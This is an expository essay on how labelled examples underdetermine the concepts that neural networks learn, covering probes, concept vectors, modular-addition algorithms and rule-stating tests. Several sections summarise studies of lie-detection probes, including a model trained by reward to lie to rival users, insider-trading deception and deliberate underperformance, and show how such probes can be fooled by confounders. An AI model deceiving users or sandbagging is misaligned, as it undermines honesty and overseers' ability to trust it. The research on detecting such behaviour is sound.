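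Test pictures can also weaken a cue instead of putting two cues in conflict. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses some pictures whose object and texture indicate different classes, and others in which one of the two is faint or missing. A network that follows texture when the two conflict may still recognise the object when the texture is missing.

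### One probe with two descriptions

The same ambiguity affects the probes that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied it in a game for language models. The instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which bit changes from trial to trial.

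| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe for the truth using only trials with allies. On those trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data, so the two would be the same probe. It could be detecting the secret bit, the prescribed answer, or some mixture of them.

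Jayabahu tested such probes on rivals using a score called AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the probability that it gives a higher number to a random trial with bit 1 than to a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

On rival trials, the probe's score for the truth and its score for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Take one rival trial with bit 1 and prescribed answer 0, and another with bit 0 and prescribed answer 1. If the probe gives the first trial the higher number, it ranks the pair correctly by the bit and incorrectly by the prescribed answer. If it gives the second trial the higher number, the reverse is true. A tie counts as half for each. So if the probe ranks 30 per cent of pairs correctly by the bit, it ranks 70 per cent correctly by the prescribed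 answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, until it lied to rivals in every trial tested. A truth probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs, which means that it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with a score of 0.994. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same test trials in all three runs, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

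Reversing the first probe's output would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would be wrong for allies wherever the original was right. A probe that works for both has to recover the bit the same way whoever asks. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and the opposite answer for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can produce that pattern. The model's internal activity must therefore contain something more than those two items.

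The probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels. The main experiments also use only one simple game. Including rivals rules out the prescribed answer, but other directions in the model's activity might fit the bit equally well, so the experiment does not identify a unique "truth direction".

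The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a retained copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on both groups again reached 1.000 in later layers of one Gemma model, but no model in that version lied to rivals reliably. The first experiment also did not show that Gemma used what the probe found. Adding the probe's direction to the activity of a model that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

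Ambiguous labels do not always produce a probe that follows the prescribed answer. Two other models trained on the game gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. For these models, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two truth probes on one Llama model under a single prompt, one trained with that prompt and the other with a different one. Both classified new ally trials perfectly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Like classifiers A and B, the two probes were indistinguishable on the ally trials.

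### A test of eight truth and lie probes

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar ambiguities in eight published probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models, some in the models' ordinary role as an assistant and some as one of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the persona.

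In the basic test, every true answer came from the assistant and every false one from a persona. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the persona's instructions. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on this test. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the true and false answers after the same persona's instructions. One probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

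They also built three sets of cases to separate truth from things that often accompany it:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt gives examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. A false answer then becomes more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express that belief.
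- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones.

The table gives the scores of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means that the probe ranked every true answer above every false one.

| What the probe's training used | Same persona instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
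|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| A large set of true and false replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The question "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe's three kinds of example | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

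Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three sets. All but one scored below 0.4 on compliance, so they usually ranked a wrong answer in the requested format above a correct answer in a different format. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but ranked every pair in the persona belief set backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on ordinary true and false statements, negated statements, and questions that the model was told to answer falsely. On those questions, the false answer was both the compliant one and the more probable one, so the labels no longer fitted "compliant" or "likely" as well as "true". Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's success on tests built on the same separation is no great surprise. Its score of 0.976 with shared persona instructions is better evidence that it tracks truth, because its training data contained no personas.

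The three sets do not cover every alternative. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three sets but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona's instructions. Something other than the three known confounders probably caused its errors, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that more confounders remain to be found. One of these could cause errors in their own probe too.

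Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, changed which information a probe could use. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports by a model that had engaged in insider trading, where it scored 0.706. They then limited the probe to a small set of directions in the model's activity, using labelled insider-trading cases only to help choose the directions, and the score rose to 0.929. When a language model chose the directions without any insider-trading data, by judging which seemed likely to generalise, the score was 0.881. The same method helped much less with deliberate underperformance on tests, where the score rose from 0.606 to 0.662. The training labels were the same throughout, so the improvement came from restricting which of the functions that fit those labels the probe could learn.

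### Concepts specified by examples

Researchers also use examples to specify the concept they are looking for inside a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, the directions in a layer's activity that best separate examples of a concept from other inputs. To find the vector for "striped", they compared pictures of striped things with random pictures.

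Kim and colleagues then test whether moving a picture's activity slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". If v is the vector and h is the score as a function of the layer's activity, the sensitivity is ∇h · v, the rate at which the score changes in direction v. The final measure is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless the results differ consistently from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the vectors is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical variation.

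A stable vector can still mix two concepts. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three that matched best were all pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives often wear suits and ties. Using more random pictures would make such a vector more stable, but few of them would show a chief executive in casual clothes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this mixing of concepts entanglement, and points out that a test for one concept also measures the effect of the other. Kim and colleagues partly address the problem by replacing the random pictures with chosen ones, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped".

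Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, so such vectors can be checked against them. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, made a vector for each concept by taking the average activity for texts about it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. One concept was "abelian group", a group in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter. Texts about the rearrangements of three objects, which form a non-abelian group, scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers under addition, which form an abelian one.

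Across many concepts, the vectors separated instances from non-instances with scores of only 0.44 to 0.67. They reflected how closely related two concepts were, but so did simple word statistics from the texts. Gangloff then trained a probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The probe distinguished true statements from near misses with scores of about 0.85 on one model and 0.98 on another. So the models represented which things fall under which concept, but examples of texts about a concept mostly picked out its topic.

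The overlap score for matching single units with human concepts comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), which uses a collection of labelled pictures called Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts a unit as active only at the 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection where its activation is highest. Both papers acknowledge that the method cannot recognise a concept that has no label in Broden. Freiesleben adds that even in the network found to be most interpretable, only a small fraction of the units passed the low threshold of 4 per cent overlap with any concept. Only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit.

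### Räz on partial extensions

According to Räz, all these methods depend on partial extensions, which include only some of the things a concept applies to. A partial extension is compatible with many meanings, so it cannot establish which concept a network has learned. In Räz's example, a network learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and one of its units was most active on the parts of pictures that people label "airplane". But the network might be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which would occupy the same parts of the pictures.

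He connects this with what Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and more pictures would not help the linguist decide, because a rabbit is present exactly when its undetached parts are. The shiny tube is an easier case, since a picture of a barred metal pipe could distinguish the concept "shiny tube" from the concept "airplane".

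Räz also applies an argument from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who pointed out that the best explanation on a list may be the best of a bad lot. Even if "airplane" fits a unit better than any other label in the collection, the collection may lack the concept that the unit detects. People can look at the pictures and suggest other labels, but the same parts of a picture always have several descriptions.

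Räz proposes combining methods that are likely to fail in different ways. Feature visualization, for example, creates an artificial picture that makes a unit as active as possible, instead of searching through existing pictures. If feature visualization and concept activation vectors both indicate the same concept, their agreement is less likely to be due to a flaw in one method. It is weaker evidence against a rival concept that both methods would miss. A person who sees an airplane-like shape in the artificial picture still has to decide whether it is an airplane or a barred tube. Räz accepts that combining methods cannot give absolute confirmation. He also suggests testing the methods on synthetic data with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects, which would give researchers more control over what the examples mean.

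Knowing exactly which cases activate a unit might not settle what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activity, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. Examples can help locate a vehicle, but whether it represents cats or cat-shaped things also depends on what gives a representation its content, which philosophers dispute.

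### Ruling out one intension at a time

In the three-feature example, every new label halves the number of functions that fit. Suppose the trainers want B. Giving the label "no" to the input that has only feature 1 rules out A and seven other functions, but B still fits, and so does the function that requires both features. Giving the label "yes" to the input that has only feature 2 rules out the function that requires both and leaves four. Labels for the last two inputs reduce the four to two and then to B alone.

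Real input domains are far too large for this. Even if trainers labelled half of the 2^100 black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, 2^(2^99) functions would still fit the labels. Instead, people think of a plausible rival and look for inputs on which it differs from the target. This works well against a known rival, as it did in the rival trials of Jayabahu's game, but it can miss a rival that nobody has thought of, like whatever misled the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. Knowing what networks tend to learn can help people choose which rivals to test. For a shape classifier, colour would be a sensible choice.

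Testing a trained network on separating cases can also show that it has the wrong concept, but the test doesn't change that concept. Scimeca and colleagues' mixed pictures revealed that networks relied on colour, but the networks would have needed training on such pictures to learn shape instead. Trainers must also know which answer they want. If they have never decided whether a picture of a toy dog counts as a dog, the picture cannot yet separate the target concept from a rival.

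No set of labelled inputs can separate two senses that share an intension. If two classifiers compute the same function by different steps, any label that rules out one also rules out the other. Labelled pictures cannot separate "triangular" from "trilateral", for example, because no picture shows a figure that is one but not the other. To tell such classifiers apart, researchers need evidence about how each one reaches its labels.

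## Whether networks that agree on every input share a concept

Researchers can most easily study how a network reaches its labels when the task is small enough for them to check every input. One such task is addition modulo 59, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and keeping the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. A network for this task is a classifier with 59 labels, one for each answer, and its input domain contains 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs.

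Two networks that label every pair correctly compute the same function. They therefore have the same concept of a pair that adds up to 11 if a concept is an intension, but their concepts may differ if a concept is a sense and a procedure can be a sense.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and described two algorithms that give perfect accuracy. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already discovered the first, the clock. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. If the modulus is 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face, and each number a has the coordinates x = cos(30a°) and y = sin(30a°).

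To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Place 10 at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. Multiply the coordinates to find the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. The formula is (x₁x₂ − y₁y₂, x₁y₂ + y₁x₂), which gives (0.87, 0.5). This point is at 30°, since 300 + 90 = 390, or one full turn plus 30.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the far side, scores −1.

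The pizza algorithm works inside the circle:

1. Place 10 and 3 on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07). This point is at 15°, half of 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their averages on the same line through the centre. The average of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, while the average of 5 and 8 is at 195°, on the opposite side.
3. Work out which answer's line is closest. The points near each line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

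The third step needs only absolute values. If X is the sum of the two x-coordinates and Y is the sum of the two y-coordinates, one version calculates

α = (|X| − |Y|)/2 and β = (|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/(2√2),

and gives each answer c the score α cos(30c°) + β sin(30c°). For 10 + 3, α is about 0.183 and β about 0.095. The answer 1 scores 0.21, ahead of 0.18 for 0 and 0.17 for 2. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated calculations in trained networks.

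The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour circle, the average of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network got all of them right.

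Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its design. The clock requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that controls how much information each position takes from the others. The pizza uses absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues built a series of networks that ranged from fixed attention to fully learned attention. Networks with little learned attention usually learned the pizza, and those with more learned the clock, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Some networks may use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

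### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score changes when the first number's point moves slightly with how it changes when the second number's point does. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so the changes are the same and the measure is 1. For the clock formula, the measure equals the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is −0.87 for 10 and 3 and averages 0 over all pairs. The trained pizza network scored 0.99 and the trained clock network 0.33, so the clock network did not match its formula exactly.

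The other measure, distance irrelevance, is based on the score of the correct answer. In the pizza algorithm, this score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With the formulas above, the correct answer scores 0.77 for 0 + 1 but only 0.21 for 10 + 3, while in the clock algorithm it scores 1 for both. The measure divides the typical variation in this score among pairs the same distance apart by the variation among all pairs, so a low value means that distance explains most of the variation. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

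Distance irrelevance requires only the networks' scores, not their internal activity. If a classifier's intension is a function that gives scores, as in the model of Schlangen and colleagues, the two networks have different intensions because their scores differ. They share an intension only if it is a function that gives labels.

### How deep the difference goes

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

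Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split into smaller divisors in this way, but different circles can do a similar job. Suppose each number on one circle is 17/59 of a turn from the next. The closest numbers to 0 are then 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. On a circle with steps of 3/59 of a turn, the closest are 20 and 39, followed by 19 and 40. If some hidden units raise the scores of 0 and its neighbours on the first circle, and others do the same for the second, only 0 is raised by both. Real units respond to wider ranges, so a network needs more circles, but McCracken and colleagues show that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

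They also use the example of breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving on to their neighbours. Programmers can store the list of points in different ways and produce very different machine code, but they have still written a breadth-first search.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, question whether trained networks use the clock at all. In the first hidden layer, before each unit cuts off negative values, its total for a pair of numbers at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is roughly

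cos(θ₁ + φ) + cos(θ₂ + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for that unit. If φ and ψ are equal, the total becomes X cos φ − Y sin φ. It then depends only on X and Y, the two sums that the pizza algorithm uses, so the activity of all such units on one circle forms a flat disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation among units tuned to the same circle, and the points formed a disc.

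Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Networks with learned attention and networks with fixed attention gave similar results. The exception was a design that received the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of combined. Its activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of the two numbers separate. They still regard all four designs as variations on one solution, because adding the coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

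But that addition loses the order of the inputs. On the disc, 10 followed by 3 has the same point as 3 followed by 10, whereas on the torus they have different points. This doesn't affect addition, because both orders have the same sum. But in subtraction modulo 12, 10 − 3 is 7 and 3 − 10 is 5, so no later layer could compute the right answer from the disc alone.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found small but statistically significant differences in how the units of the two kinds of transformer responded. On a scale where 0 means two sets of results have the same distribution, the transformers were only 0.03 apart in where their units were most active, but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. Neither of the 2023 measures always separates the two designs, but gradient symmetricity still differs greatly between them on average. There is good evidence that the original clock network resembled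 the pizza network more than people had thought, but weaker evidence that the remaining differences are unimportant.

Even networks that use the same algorithm can spread it over different numbers of units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 units in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. They measured the layer's effective size, which gives little weight to units with weak outgoing connections. It was about 154 units with a standard training method and about 254 when they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every unit. Both kinds of network used the same calculation with circles.

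The larger circuits kept working better when Sager and colleagues deleted units at random. The smaller ones could lose more units to careful pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly idle. Accuracy on pairs held out of training was 99.8 per cent for the standard method and 97.6 per cent for the altered one, so the networks being compared did not compute exactly the same function. But when the researchers switched to the altered method after a network had learned to add, the calculation spread over more units and its accuracy did not fall.

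### Two networks that draw the same skull

The best-known comparison of this kind uses picture-drawing networks rather than classifiers. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents for the next set. Each picture came from a small network that computed a point's colour from its two coordinates and its distance from the centre. An evolutionary program randomly changed the networks' weights and wiring. Users had no set target, and one line of pictures eventually led to a skull.

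Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout and new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same colour at every point. They describe the two skulls as effectively identical. The input domain is the set of points in the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does on that domain. Labelling each point "light" or "dark" would turn either network into a classifier, although tiny differences in colour might make the two disagree on a few labels.

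Each hidden unit also has an activity value at every point, so Kumar and colleagues could draw a picture for each unit. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones. Different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units showed irregular patches and fine stripes, and symmetry appeared only in the output.

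Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They argue that the evolved network represents the skull as symmetric, and they call the trained network an "imposter".

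A tidy representation can look untidy if its features are spread over many units. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues combined the units' activity in a different way and moved all the weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured. They hand-picked the weight changes in the main comparison to show both networks at their best, but also published the full set. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

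They suspect that the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The evolved network's history seems to have left a clear trace in its weights, unlike the different histories in the dog and twin-dog example, which left none.

### Criticism and later tests

Later work suggests that gradient descent is only part of the explanation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the hidden units showed clear symmetry. They also trained densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units whose activity closely matched another unit's. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its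 remaining units became more orderly.

Do and colleagues scored networks by changing one weight at a time and asking a model that can interpret pictures whether the result still showed, say, a skull. The score is the proportion of weights that pass this test. Three standard ways of removing weights scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The researchers' own method always scored above 0 and did better with a better training procedure, but it worked well only when the number of layers suited the picture. Do and colleagues accept that the model's judgment of the pictures is an imperfect test.

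In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including two of the four people behind the original comparison, added a second network during training. The second network was trained to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, while the first was trained to draw the butterfly and keep its activity easy to reconstruct. This produced a nearly identical butterfly with much more regular hidden units, which weakens the earlier suggestion that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be necessary.

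In a separate test on division modulo 97, the best version of their method cut the typical number of training steps a transformer needed to solve new problems correctly from 98,000 to 8,000. Regular activity may therefore help networks learn, although some versions of the method prevented most networks from solving new problems correctly. Sheppard and colleagues also accept that researchers cannot yet reliably tell a fractured representation from a good one that is just unfamiliar.

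*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI agents chose the pictures. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull the agents evolved also changed smoothly when researchers altered its network. This smoothness therefore probably does not depend on human taste, though a single skull is limited evidence.

Kumar and colleagues extend their argument to language models, but their evidence there is a difference in output. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, then got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Someone who thinks concepts are intensions can explain that difference without looking inside the model. GPT-4 gets both right, and Kumar and colleagues say you can't tell from its answers whether it now uses one method for both.

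### Whether alterations reveal concepts

Someone who thinks concepts are senses can argue that networks that agree on every input still pick out cases in different ways, and that these differences appear when someone alters the networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match on every observed output and still respond differently to an intervention.

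The clock and pizza formulas above both give 1 for 10 + 3, but they use the positions of the numbers differently. Suppose someone doubles both coordinates of 10, which moves it to twice its distance from the centre, and then adds 3. The clock still gives 1, because doubling a point's distance does not change its angle. In the pizza algorithm, the average moves towards 10, and the formulas give 9.

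A defender of intensions can reply that this experiment changes the function. The doubled point does not represent any number in the original domain, so the different answers show only that the two altered classifiers have different intensions. The same reply applies when a changed weight ruins one skull and makes the other wink. We usually accept that two people can share the concept of a prime number even if the same head injury would affect their arithmetic differently.

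Further training is a better argument for the sense view, because what people can easily learn next often depends on how they think of something. A student who thinks of triangles in terms of their angles may find a theorem about angles easier than one who thinks of them in terms of their sides. Similarly, the torus, unlike the disc, keeps the order of the two numbers, which subtraction requires.

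But a network can also learn faster for reasons unrelated to sense. Sager and colleagues' smaller circuits learned subtraction faster mainly because they had spare units, and spare capacity is not a way of thinking about addition. Faster learning is evidence of different senses only if it can be shown to come from how the network represents the original task.

### Which level to compare

Whether the networks share a concept also depends on how much detail one includes. The table compares three of the designs for addition modulo 59, assuming each labels every pair correctly.

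| What one compares | Learned attention and fixed attention | Fixed attention and side-by-side inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Same | Same |
| Narrowing down the answer with several circles | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first layer's activity | Nearly the same | Different |
| Steps for combining the two numbers | Disputed | Different |
| Exact weights | Different | Different |

A defender of intensions needs only the first row, but a defender of senses has to choose among the others. The number of circles matters for predicting how a network performs with a larger modulus, and the steps matter for predicting which pairs it gets wrong after losing a circle. If the right level depends on what someone wants to predict, two networks can share a sense for one purpose but not another, much as Poernomo's account allows. But in that case there is no single fact about whether they share a concept.

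Even the most abstract of these levels excludes some systems that give the right labels. A table that stores all 3,481 answers computes the same function without using any circles. Many people would hesitate to say that the table has a concept of addition modulo 59. Expecting it to fail on new cases would not justify that hesitation, because this domain has no new cases, and a trained network has no position for the number 59 either. But the table does lack a way to get from some answers to others. Sager and colleagues' networks trained on 60 per cent of the pairs and got nearly all of the rest right, while a table built from the same examples would have had no entries for the other 40 per cent.

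## Whether a model applies the definition it states

A language model can define a category, sort examples into it and produce new examples, so researchers can compare the cases that fit the model's definition with the cases it accepts. They can't test a table of stored sums or a network whose only outputs are 59 labels this way, because neither can state a rule. In most of these tests the model has to supply the rule itself, unlike in tests with written policies.

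### Correct definitions and failed applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, a model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. In generation, it writes an instance that meets extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it changes an example, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

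Mancoridis and colleagues found that models still failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks after defining the concept correctly. They also got about 28 per cent of the classification answers wrong. The paper gives this rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

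Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages. They define an interpretation as a function that marks every relevant text, whether a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of texts such that any person who marks all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it marks every text in a keystone correctly but gets some other text wrong.

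A keystone for people may not work for models, because how informative a test question is depends on which mistakes the test-taker might make. In the three-feature example, suppose the target is B, the presence of feature 2, and the only mistake people make is to learn A, the presence of feature 1. A single input with feature 1 alone is then a keystone, because anyone who labels it correctly must have learned B. For a learner that could have any of the 256 functions, the keystone is all eight inputs.

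The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students can memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone for people either. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group, which is a serious gap because the claim is about how models differ from people. The post halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification values, so the 40 per cent figures should stand.

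Another test measured how often models contradicted themselves. A model wrote an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in only about 1.5 per cent. A model with a consistent but mistaken concept would pass this test. If its concept of a haiku required lines of five, eight and five syllables, it would both write and accept such poems. Contradictions therefore suggest that no single class fits both what the model writes and what it accepts. Some may only be slips in writing, as when a poet miscounts syllables and notices the mistake afterwards.

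### Rules learned from examples

Haikus and Nash equilibria have names, so a model can learn their definitions from its training texts. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", that a model has to work out from labelled examples. Each input was a string of five words or numbers. The models had to label new strings and, in a separate task, state the rule.

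Altered strings helped to establish which rule a model's labels followed. If the rule is about the word "dog", a string with "DOG" tests whether capitals matter. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still be using a stranger rule, such as "contains 'lizard' or the made-up word 'zyrpluk'". They accepted a stated rule that differed from the intended one if it described the model's own labels on a wide range of strings. Their test therefore compares the stated rule with the model's learned concept, not just with the target concept.

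GPT-3 stated 7 per cent of the rules correctly and GPT-4 stated 72 per cent, counting only the three kinds of rule that each model applied best. Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on ten kinds of rule, until it labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. It still stated none of 200 rules correctly. Even after training on correct explanations, it never stated a rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds.

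A model might also fail to state the right rule because the examples fit several rules. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, excluded this explanation by giving models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify one concept among all those allowed. Each input had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium and high, and the concept depended on at most four of them. Four open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, labelled 67 to 83 per cent of new inputs correctly. When Liu and colleagues applied the models' stated rules to new inputs, only 50 to 63 per cent of the labels were correct, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The stated rules usually included nearly all the attributes.

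Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model in two ways:

| Training | New inputs labelled correctly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling inputs | 98% | 97% |

The second model could state a rule but not sort inputs by it, and the further-trained GPT-3 had the opposite problem. Training on both tasks almost eliminated the gap between stating and sorting, and the improvement carried over to rules that combined attributes in new ways. But this does not show that the model used its stated rule to label inputs, because it may have learned two separate skills that both match the target.

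People can also state a rule less precisely than they apply it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned from examples which objects were "wudsy", and described rules that were generally much less specific than the ones they seemed to apply. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), people and models that stated the hidden rules better also tended to complete tasks more efficiently. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. It may be lower for models partly because some succeeded by retrieving earlier examples without working out a rule.

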